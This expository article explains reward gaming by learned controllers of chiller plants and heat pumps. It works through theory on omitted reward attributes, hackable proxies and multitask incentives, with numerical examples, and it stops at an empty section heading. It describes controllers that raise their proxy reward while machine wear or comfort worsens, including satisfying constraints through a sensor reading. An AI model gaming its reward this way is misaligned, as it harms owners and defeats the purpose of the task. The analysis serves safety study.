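# Reward gaming by learned controllers whose true objective is only partly measured

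## What a learned controller optimises and what its owner wants

A learned controller is a program that sets equipment from sensor readings, using a rule learned in training rather than one written by an engineer. The training method is usually reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program by trial and error to raise a numerical score. Engineers have applied it to pumps, valves, heaters and whole cooling plants. A computer has to be able to calculate the score, so in practice it is based on sensor and meter readings. The owner's goal is usually broader. A building owner wants low energy bills, but also comfortable tenants and machines that last. Reward gaming, also known as reward hacking, occurs when the controller raises the score in a way that makes the overall outcome worse for the owner.

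### A chiller plant and its controllers

A large building's cooling plant makes a good running example, and *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes one in unusual detail. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-management firm Trane, put learned controllers in charge of cooling at a university campus and a commercial complex, and reported energy savings of about 9% and 13%.

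Such a plant moves heat between loops of water. Cold water runs through coils in the building and takes heat from the indoor air. The warmed water returns to the plant, where a refrigeration machine called a chiller transfers the heat to a second loop, the condenser water. Outdoor cooling towers shed that heat by evaporation. Sensors report temperatures, flows, power draw and which machines are running.

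An actuator is anything the controller can set. One of the sites had twelve, including a temperature for each of three chillers, the number of cooling towers and pumps in use, and the flow of condenser water. Many of these are setpoints, which are target values that a simpler, lower-level controller works to hold. That controller is typically a PID loop, which moves a valve according to how large an error is, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) describes building control as a stack of such layers, in which reinforcement learning can be added at several points. In the chiller plant, it is near the top and issues setpoints.

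Before the learned controller, a hand-written set of rules called the Sequence of Operations did this job. It is the reference controller, the baseline for judging a replacement.

Good rules are hard to write because the settings interact. Running the cooling towers harder uses more power but reduces the power the chillers need. Warmer chilled water also makes the chillers more efficient. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026), a set of simulated case studies, puts the gain at roughly 3% per kelvin. But warmer water has to flow faster to carry the same heat, and pump power rises with about the cube of the flow. In that simulated plant, when the water was warmer than about 8 °C, the pump reached full speed and the system could no longer hold the temperature of the air it supplied. On a related task in the same work, though, the learned controller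 arrived at essentially the rule that engineers already use.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a controller acts on a plant in repeated steps. The *state* is the plant's condition at a given moment, the *action* is what the controller sets, and the *reward* is a number that scores each step. The *policy* is the rule that turns observations into actions. Training searches for a policy with a high expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less.

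For the chiller plant, Luo and colleagues used 50 of the 176 available sensor readings as a stand-in for the state. The action was the list of twelve settings, and the reward was minus the energy the plant used in each five-minute step. This is a proxy reward because it stands in for the true objective, which is everything the owner wants from the plant, measured or not.

Their program chose settings by search instead of storing its policy as a single formula. Ten neural networks, retrained daily on the plant's records, predicted how much energy the plant would use under a given combination of settings, along with 24 other readings that had to stay within limits. At each step the program generated up to 100,000 combinations, discarded those that broke a rule or looked likely to breach a limit, and usually sent the plant the one with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for how much the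 networks disagreed. About 5% of the time it tried a promising but less certain option. A hand-written rule set the number of chillers running.

Most learned controllers are trained in a *simulator*, a computer model of the plant. Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator, so their controller learned on the real plant. According to *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026), most studies never go beyond simulation. But a simulator can misrepresent the plant. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes one built from a hotel's logs to train a controller for cooling valves. In those logs, hot rooms went with open valves because the old controller opened valves when rooms got hot. For some units, the simulator reproduced that correlation but not the cooling effect of opening the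 valve.

### A hidden state and an incomplete goal

Partial observation can mean two different things. With a *partly observed state*, the sensors reveal only part of the plant's condition. With a *partly observed objective*, some component of the owner's goal has no sensor or is left out of the reward.

First, the system's state may be only partly measured. In the factory heating network that Lademann and colleagues studied, water in the hot-water store settles in layers of different temperature, and three sensors are too few to measure accurately how much heat the store holds. The chiller plant also has hidden conditions, because scale and dirt build up on heat exchangers over months and temperature sensors drift out of calibration. More sensors would help, and so would a better estimate from past readings. A controller with an accurate figure for the stored heat could time its heating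 better.

A domestic heat pump's compressor wears a little each time it starts. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey (2026) point out in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* that most learned building controllers earn reward only for comfort and low energy cost, and that researchers rarely even measure how often the machine switches on and off. Under such a reward, two schedules that give the same room temperatures and the same bill score equally, even if one starts the compressor ten times as often. Even perfect sensors would not change this, because the controller issues the on and off commands itself and so already has access to a complete record of starts.

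The remedy has to go into the reward. Ahmed and colleagues divided the price of a compressor, about €2,000, by its rated life of about 150,000 starts, and charged the controller €0.0133 per start. (That in turn does nothing for a controller with too few sensors in its hot-water tank.)

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) makes the same distinction in more general terms. Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the agent receives the correct reward even when other parts of the world are hidden, but an office-cleaning robot's reward has to be based on its imperfect view of the mess. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it can get the reward by closing its eyes. The paper adds that, in principle, some reward defined in terms of actions and observations is always equivalent to the true objective, but this reward often involves long-term dependencies too complicated to use in practice.

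### Where each part of the goal ends up

Here is what the control system does with each thing the chiller plant's owner cares about.

| Part of the owner's goal | What happens to it | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Energy used by the plant | Sets the reward at every step | Rewarded |
| Water temperature within limits | Rules out some actions | Constrained |
| Run hours of each chiller | Can be added up from the on/off log | Recorded only |
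| Occupants' comfort, machine wear | No direct sensor | Unmeasured |

Even energy use, the part of the objective that is rewarded, is only partly measured. A reward that counts the chiller plant's energy leaves out the fans that blow air through the building, and in the simulated plant described above, the fans used part of the extra energy that overly warm water required.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) remark in *Correlated Proxies* that constraining a controller, though it looks safer than rewarding it, only moves the difficulty from specifying a reward to specifying constraints. Luo and colleagues encountered this difficulty with a controller that had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on sensor readings. The facility managers could easily recognise a violation when they saw one, but they found it harder to list every possible violation in advance, which nobody had ever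 asked them to do.

A constraint also applies to a sensor reading, not to the water's actual temperature. At one site, the plant's main supply sensor had an upper limit of 45 °F (about 7 °C), and the sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main one. The learned controller set the chiller to 47 °F, which brought the main sensor to exactly 45 °F. Luo and colleagues count this as a sensible correction for a miscalibrated sensor, which it is if the main sensor is accurate. If the main sensor were reading low, the same behaviour would deliver water warmer than the managers allowed while satisfying every constraint.

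Run hours belong to the recorded group because Luo and colleagues did not let the controller choose the order in which the chillers ran. Balancing the machines' use takes weeks, and the controller planned minutes ahead. Run hours are a held-out measurement, meaning a quantity that someone records but that enters neither the reward nor the constraints. Training did not directly influence them, so they can serve as a check.

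Comfort is the hardest to measure. Luo and colleagues report that occupants stayed as comfortable as before, on the grounds that the controller respected the building managers' limits. Similarly, *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which presents a simulator for such plants, treats the chilled-water temperature range as translating directly into comfort. That is reasonable for temperature, but limits on water temperature don't capture air quality or daylight. In a survey of two Norwegian buildings that Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite, occupants rated poor air quality and lack of daylight as slightly more important than uncomfortable temperature.

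The plant had a rule that chillers may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, which limits one cause of wear, but no sensor measures the wear itself.

Where a quantity is too hard or expensive to measure continuously, the process industries often use a "soft sensor", a model that estimates it from easier measurements. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) surveys the practice. A soft sensor lets the reward cover a quantity that was previously unmeasured, but the controller is then rewarded for the estimate rather than the quantity itself. The heat pump shows how much this difference can matter. With a penalty on each start, one training algorithm produced a controller with no restarts in two simulated fortnights. But the program counted the compressor as "on" at anything above 0.1% of capacity, and the controller at times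 held it below 1%. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge that a real variable-speed machine needs something like 10% to 20% to keep running, so by that standard some of those low stretches would be stops.

### Telling gaming from other outcomes

Let ΔP be the change in the proxy reward, and ΔT the change in the true objective, when a learned controller replaces the reference controller under comparable conditions. Reward gaming means that ΔP is positive and that the way the controller raised the proxy made ΔT negative. This definition excludes losses due to bad luck, such as the failure of a pump that would have failed that month anyway.

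| Proxy reward | True objective | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Success |
| Up | Down | Reward gaming |
| Down on the real plant, after success in simulation | Not needed for the verdict | Transfer failure |
| Up, but within the noise | Undetermined | No finding |

The definition draws on two earlier ones. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) describe what could go wrong. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if the two rank at least one pair of policies in opposite order. Laidlaw and colleagues ask whether a particular policy, after training on the proxy, does worse on the true reward than some base policy, which for a building would naturally be the existing rules. They use the base policy as a threshold, so that a mediocre result does not count as gaming. They also use it to define a reasonable proxy, which must be positively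 correlated with the true reward in the situations the base policy produces. Without this condition, a controller trained on the exact opposite of the true objective would count as gaming when it made things worse. The test in the table also requires that the proxy went up, to distinguish gaming from transfer failure.

Lademann and colleagues report a learned controller that did well in simulation but poorly on a real heating network. In simulation it beat the rule-based controller on total reward, −1,345 against −1,839 over 90 days. On the real network, over three days, it scored −297 against the rule-based controller's −95. The real runs had different starting conditions, so those two totals are not strictly comparable, but the learned controller was also worse on normalised measures of cost, supply temperature, efficiency and wear. This is a clear transfer failure rather than gaming, because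 the controller did badly on the objective it was trained for.

The case where the controller finds nothing is probably easier to mistake for success. Weather and building load change a plant's energy use a good deal regardless of what controls it, so a small saving over two mild weeks may have nothing to do with the controller.

The simulated half of the heating study is harder to judge. Total reward improved and operating costs fell from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the average run of the combined heat and power units dropped from 15.6 hours to 4.4. Shorter runs mean more starts and more wear. One component getting worse does not by itself make ΔT negative, and this was probably not gaming, since the manufacturer's minimum is 3 hours and an owner might well accept the trade. That depends on how much weight the owner gives to each start, and Lademann and colleagues note that wear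 is among the objectives that operators cannot directly express in money.

None of this implies intention. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes an exploit in the reward as, for the program, "a valid strategy like any other". The chiller program ranks combinations of settings by predicted energy, and the ranking doesn't account for whether a meeting room is stuffy. Designers can sometimes spot an exploit beforehand. Ali and colleagues gave their hotel controller no bonus for using less energy than its target, because such a bonus could have rewarded it for closing a valve while the rooms overheated. So far their controller has only issued advice, which nobody carries out, so its effect on guests is unknown.

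### Why the evidence comes in two kinds

Applying the test requires the sign of ΔT, and how to find it depends on the setting. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents small artificial worlds, each with a reward that the learning program receives and a separate performance function, hidden from the program, that encodes what the designers want. Because both functions are written down, anyone can run a trained program and compute both scores. The same holds for a theorem or a simulated plant, where somebody has defined the true objective.

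On a real plant, that second function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for, and neither the program nor the designer has access to it. Leike and colleagues say the same of real-world cases generally. The energy meter measures ΔP. For ΔT, the owner has complaints, repair bills that may arrive years later, and any held-out measurements someone recorded.

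## Theory: what happens to the parts of a goal left out of the reward

Leaving compressor wear out of a reward can make the compressor wear out faster only if the controller can earn more reward by wearing it out. Theorists have tried to work out when it can, but their conclusions hold only under stated assumptions, some of which fit a cooling plant badly.

### Attributes that share a resource

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives the most direct model of omission. It describes the world by L numbers called attributes, each of which the owner would like to be higher. For a cooling plant, these might be energy efficiency, water efficiency, machine life and comfort. The true objective is the owner's utility function U, which depends on all L attributes. The proxy reward depends on only J of them, where J is smaller than L. Both functions increase whenever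 any attribute they include increases.

The list of attributes, s, must satisfy a resource constraint, C(s) ≤ 0. C increases in every attribute, so reducing one attribute always frees room for more of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume "complete optimisation", meaning that, given enough time, the controller brings the proxy reward arbitrarily close to the highest value the constraint allows, or raises it without limit if there is no highest value.

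They prove in Theorem 1 that if the plant settles into a steady state under such a controller, every attribute missing from the reward ends at its floor. The short proof begins by assuming the opposite, that the plant settled with machine life above its floor.

1. Lower machine life slightly. Because C increases in every attribute, the constraint now has some slack.
2. Use the slack to raise energy economy by a small amount. C is continuous, so some small rise always fits.
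3. The new state is feasible and earns more reward than the steady state did.
4. Under complete optimisation, no feasible state can earn more than the steady state. So machine life cannot have been above its floor.

Nothing here depends on the search method, or on the controller having any representation of machine life.

Something similar happened in the chiller plant, where Luo and colleagues' controller ran the supply water at its 45 °F limit. Somebody chose that limit, and whether running at it does harm depends on where it was set. Managers who are content with water at 45 °F lose nothing, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome may not even be suboptimal.

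### A worked example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its four attributes are advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. In their plots, utility first rises and then falls below its starting level, whichever two of the four attributes the reward contains.

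The same arithmetic applies to the cooling plant. In this example, the reward is energy economy plus water economy, machine life and comfort are left out, and all four floors are zero. The old rules run the plant at (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78), which uses the whole resource and keeps machine life and comfort high. The two rewarded attributes then rise together while the two omitted ones fall together, always using the full 100.

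| Energy and water economy, each | Machine life and comfort, each | Proxy reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.00 | 17.56 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 6.78 | 2.00 | 13.56 | 17.56 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

True utility rises at first because the old rules neglected energy and water. It peaks when all four attributes are equal and is back at its starting value when the proxy reaches 13.56. The owner is therefore worse off than at the start only in the last 0.58 of the proxy's 10.14 rise, or about 6%. True utility is falling steeply by then. In the third row, one more unit of energy economy reduces machine life by about 3.4 units, compared with 0.3 in the first. The meters would not reveal the peak, because the proxy keeps rising through it.

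This path is only an illustration, because the theorem determines the plant's final state but not how it gets there. A controller that first let machine life and comfort drop to zero, and only then improved energy and water, would lower true utility from 17.56 to 4 before raising it to 14.14.

The effect also depends on the starting point, and a badly run plant can gain from an incomplete reward even under complete optimisation. If the plant had been running at (2, 2, 2, 2) under the old rules, well inside the constraint, the same final state would have raised true utility from 8 to 14.14, even though the controller would still have reduced machine life and comfort to zero.

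### When the loss has no limit

The damage in the example is modest because no attribute can go below zero. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which the damage can be arbitrarily large. For every utility level u, the set of states that satisfy the constraint and give the owner at least u must be compact (closed and bounded). Loosely, this means that pushing the plant far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. If the condition holds, then for every incomplete reward and every u, however low, a low enough minimum for any one omitted attribute guarantees that true utility falls to u or below. If the condition fails, this guarantee doesn't hold for at least one incomplete reward.

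Suppose utility is x + y, the reward is x alone, and the constraint is eˣ + eʸ ≤ 2. At x = y = 0, utility is 0. From there, the controller can raise x only by lowering y, and x can't exceed 0.69 because eˣ can't exceed 2. Utility ends at −9.3 if y has a floor of −10, and at −99.3 if the floor is −100.

If the constraint is instead x + y ≤ 0, the controller can raise x as far as the lower bound on y allows. Each unit lost from y is a unit gained in x, so utility stays at 0 and omitting y from the reward does no harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell trace the difference to what they call sensitivity, the extra utility from an attribute divided by the extra resource it uses. Utility can fall without limit if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows and some technical conditions hold.

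Diminishing returns of that kind are plausible for a building, but its losses have a limit. A controller can destroy a heat pump's €2,000 compressor only once, though the total loss may well exceed that price if the house freezes.

The constraint is a bigger worry because it requires every sacrifice to free something the controller can use, which excludes goals that improve together. If smoother running both saved energy and spared the machines, then wearing out the machines would free no energy, and the proof of Theorem 1 would fail at its first step. Whether a given plant behaves this way has to be measured.

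### Piece rates and neglected machines

Economists had already studied the problem with human workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a factory that pays workers by the piece. If the employer can check the quality of the pieces but not how workers treat the equipment, workers may abuse the machines they share. In the model, a worker (the agent) divides effort among tasks at some personal cost. The employer (the principal) sees noisy signals of some tasks and pays a wage that is linear in those signals.

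Their formula for two tasks shows what the answer depends on. Task 1 is output, which the employer can measure, and task 2 is maintenance, which the employer cannot. The best rate of pay for measured output is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. The C terms are second derivatives of the worker's cost, r is the worker's aversion to risk, and σ₁² is the noise in the measurement. A controller that maximises expected reward is not averse to risk, so r is zero and the denominator is 1.

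C₁₂/C₂₂ is the effort a worker takes from maintenance for each extra unit spent on output. So the best rate is the value of output minus the value of the maintenance it displaces. If a unit of effort on either task is worth 1 and each extra unit on output takes half a unit from maintenance, the employer should pay ½. If it takes two units, the best rate is −1, a fine for output. But if C₁₂ is negative, work on one task makes the other easier, and the employer should pay more than output alone is worth. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in effect assume through their constraint that tasks compete, whereas Holmstrom and Milgrom leave this open.

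They also prove that if a job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract is a fixed wage with no incentive, even if the worker is indifferent to risk. For example, a home renovation is worthless if the contractor pays no attention to detail, and any bonus for speed would draw all the contractor's effort to speed. A fixed wage works because people do some work without a bonus. A learned controller with a constant reward has nothing to learn from, so the nearest equivalent for a plant is probably to keep the reference controller.

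A milder option is to take the task away from the agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that piece rates do less harm, or none, if somebody else can look after the machines. Luo and colleagues did much the same when they didn't let their controller choose the order in which the chillers ran.

*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) shows that when pay depends on something other than the employer's objective, incentives generally fall short of the best possible, even for an agent who is neutral about risk. The problem therefore doesn't require workers' dislike of risk, which programs don't share. The efficiency of the contract depends on how the measure relates to the objective. Economists came to call the problem "multitasking", and a survey by Prendergast (1999) links it to agents who control several instruments.

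### A fixed budget of effort

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, carry the multitask model over to AI systems, with language models mainly in mind. (A survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, tells a similar story about the same systems: training compresses a rich objective into a small score, and strong optimisation then finds what the compression lost.)

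Their model has N dimensions of quality, of which the evaluation covers K, with K smaller than N. The owner gives dimension i the weight wᵢ. Quality in each dimension rises with the effort spent on it, with diminishing returns, and total effort cannot exceed a budget B. The system behaves as if it were maximising a weighted sum of qualities, with these *effective weights*:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension the evaluation covers, where rᵢ is its weight in the reward;
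- (1 − λ)wᵢ for a dimension it doesn't cover.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far behaviour is driven by the reward rather than by the owner's objective, somehow absorbed in training. By Proposition 1, every dimension the reward does not cover gets at most as much effort as in the owner's ideal allocation, and the total value to the owner is lower than under that allocation.

The proof uses the ratio of each dimension's effective weight to its true weight, which is lowest, at 1 − λ, for the uncovered dimensions. At the best allocation, the last unit of effort adds the same reward on every dimension. If the system spent more than the ideal on an uncovered dimension, it would therefore also have to spend more than the ideal on every other dimension. The total would then exceed the budget, which is impossible.

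A controller trained only on a reward has learned none of the owner's objective, so λ is effectively 1. The effective weight of wear is then zero, and the controller puts no effort into limiting wear, as in Theorem 1.

Wang and Huang present their axioms as ones no alignment researcher should deny. Most are easy to accept for a cooling plant, where quality has several dimensions, the reward misses some of them, and training changes behaviour. The axiom of a fixed budget is harder to accept. A language model has limited computation for each answer, so what it uses on formatting it can't use to check facts. A chiller plant has limited cooling capacity, but its controller is trying to reduce energy use, not divide a fixed amount of energy between the bill and the tenants. Without a fixed total, spending more on every dimension is not a contradiction, so the proof fails. Holmstrom and Milgrom's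 workers, for example, can work more hours, so their tasks compete only to the extent that extra effort becomes more burdensome.

Even with the budget in place, the proposition compares the system with an ideal, while a plant owner wants to know whether the new controller beats the old one. Suppose two dimensions are equally valued but only one is covered, quality in each is the square root of effort, and the budget is 100. The ideal split is 50 and 50, which gives a total quality of 14.14. Suppose the old rules wasted half the budget and spent 25 on each dimension, for a total of 10. A system with λ = ½ and r₁ = ⅓ would spend 64 on the covered dimension and 36 on the other, for a total of 14. It would under-invest in the uncovered dimension, as Proposition 1 predicts, but both dimensions would be better than under the old rules. With λ = 1, all 100 would go to the covered dimension, and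 the total would be 10, the same as under the old rules.

The production side of the model also fits a plant poorly. In the model, each quality depends only on its own effort, but in a plant a single water-temperature setpoint changes chiller power, pump power and room air at once. Wang and Huang reply, without proof, that an uncovered dimension may "free-ride" on effort spent on a related one, which weakens the distortion but doesn't remove it.

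Wang and Huang offer a practical tool, the *distortion index*, Dᵢ, which is a dimension's effective weight divided by its true weight. Designers can estimate it before deployment by inspecting the reward function. If all dimensions matter equally and respond equally to effort, a higher index means more effort. But a covered dimension with an index above 1 doesn't always get more effort than the ideal, although Wang and Huang claim it does. Suppose three dimensions each have true weight 1, and the reward gives two of them weights of 2 and 100 and omits the third. With λ = ½, the first has an index of 1.5. With square-root returns, it gets less than 0.1% of the budget instead of the ideal third, because the second dimension takes nearly everything. The index is useful for comparing parts of a goal, but the threshold at 1 is unreliable.

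### Proxies that never mislead

Skalse and colleagues instead compared how the proxy and the true reward rank policies, without modeling resources or effort. They looked for *unhackable* proxies, which never rank two policies in the opposite order to the true reward.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that may clean any of three rooms, which its owner values equally. A reward that counts the attic and bedroom but not the kitchen is unhackable, because whenever one set of clean rooms scores higher than another, it is worth at least as much to the owner. A reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which the owner would prefer. Roughly, leaving things out of the reward is harmless if together they matter no more than the least important thing it includes.

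The reward for cleaning the attic and bedroom is safe when the robot makes definite choices of rooms, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, on a random 60% of days, while another always cleans only the kitchen. Under this reward the first policy scores 0.6 and the second scores 0, but the owner values them at 0.6 and 1. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the reward while leaving the owner worse off.

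Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of policies contains an open set, every non-trivial proxy is hackable unless it is equivalent to the true reward. The set contains an open set if it includes some policy together with every sufficiently small change to its action probabilities. A reward is *trivial* if it scores all policies the same, and two rewards are *equivalent* if they put all policies in the same order.

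A policy's visit counts record how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits discounted. Its expected total reward is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. A reward therefore acts as a direction in the space of visit counts, and a policy's score is how far it lies in that direction. If two rewards point in different directions, some small change in the visit counts raises the score on one and lowers it on the other, and an open set of policies always has room for that change. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't prevent this, since both sets contain open sets.

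Hackability in this sense is less serious for the owner than it sounds. A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank even one pair of policies in opposite order, however small the reversal and however unlikely training is to find either policy. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

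For a finite set of policies, however, such as all the deterministic ones in a world with finitely many states and actions, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable and not equivalent to it. One way to find such a proxy is to rotate the true reward gradually towards its opposite until the first pair of policies is about to swap places in the ranking. At that point the two policies tie, and no pair has been reversed.

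*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) fills a gap in this result. If the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line, every pair of policies ties at the same moment, and the reward at that moment is trivial. The theorem therefore needs at least three policies whose visit counts do not lie on a single line, which is rarely a problem.

The theorem shows that a safe proxy exists when the set of policies is finite, but it gives no reason to think that the proxy in use is safe. The reward for the attic alone, for example, is a hackable proxy on a list of just eight policies. The construction also produces the safe proxy by turning the true reward, which the owner was unable to write down. In practice, the owner of a chiller plant rewards low energy use because the plant has an energy meter.

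An owner could also ask for much less, a proxy that doesn't mislead when comparing the existing policy with the new one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a guarantee of this kind for a proxy corrected with feedback. The policy that is best by the corrected proxy does no worse on the true reward than the reference policy, so the proxy is unhackable on that pair. The feedback has to carry information about the true objective, so if that objective includes wear or comfort, somebody must be able to judge them.

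### When the simulator is wrong

A controller that learns in a simulator relies on a second proxy, because the simulated plant stands in for the real one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the ranking approach to this case. The paper defines two models of a plant's behaviour as *exploitable* if, under the same reward, they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. The hotel simulator that Ali and colleagues described, in which opening a valve failed to cool some rooms, could easily rank a policy of closed valves too high, which would result in transfer failure rather than reward gaming.

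The main theorem parallels the one about rewards. On any set of policies that contains an open set, every pair of models is exploitable unless one is trivial or the two are equivalent. The older proof doesn't work here because a policy's score is linear in the reward but not in the probabilities that describe the plant. The new proof is based on how small changes to the policy affect the two scores. Either some change raises one score and lowers the other, or the two scores rise and fall together everywhere and the models are equivalent.

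The theory's guarantee that a model can be both safe and different from the true objective does not extend to finite lists of policies. The proof is a small task in which every possible model ranks three given policies in the same order, so no such model exists. This doesn't show that exploitation is unavoidable on finite lists, and in that task exploitation is impossible.

More useful for an engineer is a version that ignores small reversals. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and let δ be the largest error in the simulator's next-state probabilities, measured as total variation distance (the most by which the two models can disagree about the probability of any event). Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies by more than ε in each direction. This cannot happen as long as 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps the controller looks ahead, is at most

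H = ½[(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

Suppose a controller acts every five minutes with γ = 0.99, which gives it a horizon of about 100 steps, or eight hours. Excluding reversals larger than 5% of the maximum total reward then requires that the simulator's probabilities be off by at most about 0.05%. With γ = 0.9, the horizon is 50 minutes and the limit is about 0.6%. Few building simulators could meet either limit. However, the bound covers the worst possible pair of policies, and a much cruder simulator may still rank the relevant ones correctly.

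Both this theory and that of Skalse and colleagues assume a finite number of states and actions, and a controller that observes the full state. In a plant, however, temperatures are continuous and sensors measure only part of the plant's condition. The 2026 work leaves continuous states and partial observation to future research.

### Limiting the controller or revising its reward

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, from the same year, lists limits on optimisation power among the known remedies for a misspecified reward. In the worked example, stopping early would have been enough, since the owner was still better off than at the start after 94% of the proxy's rise. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy alone doesn't show when the true objective peaks.

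Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two other remedies. One is to forbid the controller to change the omitted attributes. If the reward gives the remaining attributes their true weights, the proxy reward then differs from true utility only by a constant, so any gain in one is an equal gain in the other. The possible gain depends on the plant's starting state. From (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78), with machine life and comfort held fixed, the controller can gain nothing. From (2, 2, 2, 2), it could raise energy and water economy to 6.78 each, which would increase true utility from 8 to 17.56. But someone has to hold machine life constant without a sensor for it. Researchers have instead tried limiting how much the controller changes the overall state of the world, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect to remain hard to do robustly.

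The other remedy is to revise the reward at regular intervals. At each one, the owner looks at the state of the plant and rewards the J attributes with the highest sensitivity, those where a unit of resource currently buys the most utility. In the example these are energy and water until all four attributes reach 5, at which point the owner should stop. Each step along the way is a guaranteed improvement, on several conditions:

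- The controller is *efficient*: it lowers an omitted attribute only where this serves a rewarded one. Without this condition, it might ruin comfort for a negligible saving, and the best worst-case plan is to switch it off at once.
- The plant changes slowly compared with the interval between revisions.
- Utility is concave and the constraint convex, which is a form of diminishing returns.
- The controller doesn't interfere with the revisions.
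- The owner can see the omitted attributes at each revision, even though the reward doesn't include them.

That last condition is the hard one to meet in a building. Complaints about stuffy rooms arrive within days, so monthly revisions to the reward could account for them. Compressor wear may not show up for years, and by then the controller could be long past the point where the owner should have changed the reward.

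Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also combine the two remedies. In each round, the owner rewards the most and the least sensitive attributes and holds the others fixed. In the example, rewarding energy economy and machine life together brings both to 5, and a second round rewarding water economy and comfort brings those to 5 as well. True utility rises from 17.56 to 18.78 and then to 20, the best possible. But the owner must be able to measure machine life and comfort well enough to reward them, even if only for one round each.

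## Why more actuators leave more room for gaming

The plant's physics determine whether a controller can increase its reward by shortening the machine's life. But a controller with more actuators usually has more opportunities to do this, because it can produce the same sensor readings in more ways.

### Counting the free directions

Take a plant that has settled at a steady operating point, and let u₁, …, uₘ be small changes to its m actuators. Once the plant settles again, each sensor reading has changed by roughly a weighted sum of those changes. Suppose the controller must keep p of the readings where they were. That gives p equations, one for each reading j:

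gⱼ₁u₁ + gⱼ₂u₂ + … + gⱼₘuₘ = 0,

where gⱼᵢ is the effect of actuator i on reading j. If m is larger than p and the readings are independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), the solutions form a space of m − p dimensions. The controller can therefore move the plant in m − p independent directions while all p readings stay the same.

Wear also changes with the actuators, say by h₁u₁ + … + hₘuₘ. It stays constant along every free direction only if its coefficients are a weighted sum of the readings' coefficients. In that case the readings determine wear, so a soft sensor could calculate it from them. Otherwise, moving the actuators along almost any free direction changes wear.

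Aircraft have this kind of freedom by design, because spare control surfaces let a pilot keep steering after one fails. The test problem in *Optimal Control Prediction Method for Control Allocation* has 20 control effectors but only three turning moments to produce, which leaves 17 free directions.

The count is only a rough guide for a real plant. Most constraints are limits rather than fixed values, and a limit reduces freedom only while the plant is operating at that limit. The chiller plant could therefore have many free directions even with 83 constraints on its 12 settings. The count also leaves out time. A heat pump with one on/off switch and one room thermometer has m − p = 0, but its controller can still vary the number of compressor starts without changing the average room temperature.

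### Drift and push

*Drift* happens along free directions where the reward doesn't change. Training doesn't favor any setting over another there, so where the controller ends up depends on accidents such as its random starting values. *Push* happens along directions where the reward improves, and training moves the plant that way until something stops it.

Drift can reduce or increase wear. It is not reward gaming by itself, because the proxy reward doesn't rise, but it can still leave the owner worse off. Push is more dangerous than drift when it increases wear, because the controller then does so consistently and as far as it can.

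With a single reward, one can always choose the m − p free directions so that at most one of them changes the reward. An additional actuator therefore adds another direction in which the controller can drift without changing the reward, but not a second direction in which the reward pushes it. The new actuator can make that push steeper but not less steep, because the controller can leave the actuator alone.

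Drift is also easier to prevent than push. A tiny penalty for departing from the old settings is enough to stop drift, because drifting brings no gain in reward. To stop push, the penalty has to outweigh the gain in reward, including any part that comes from real improvement.

### A plant with three actuators

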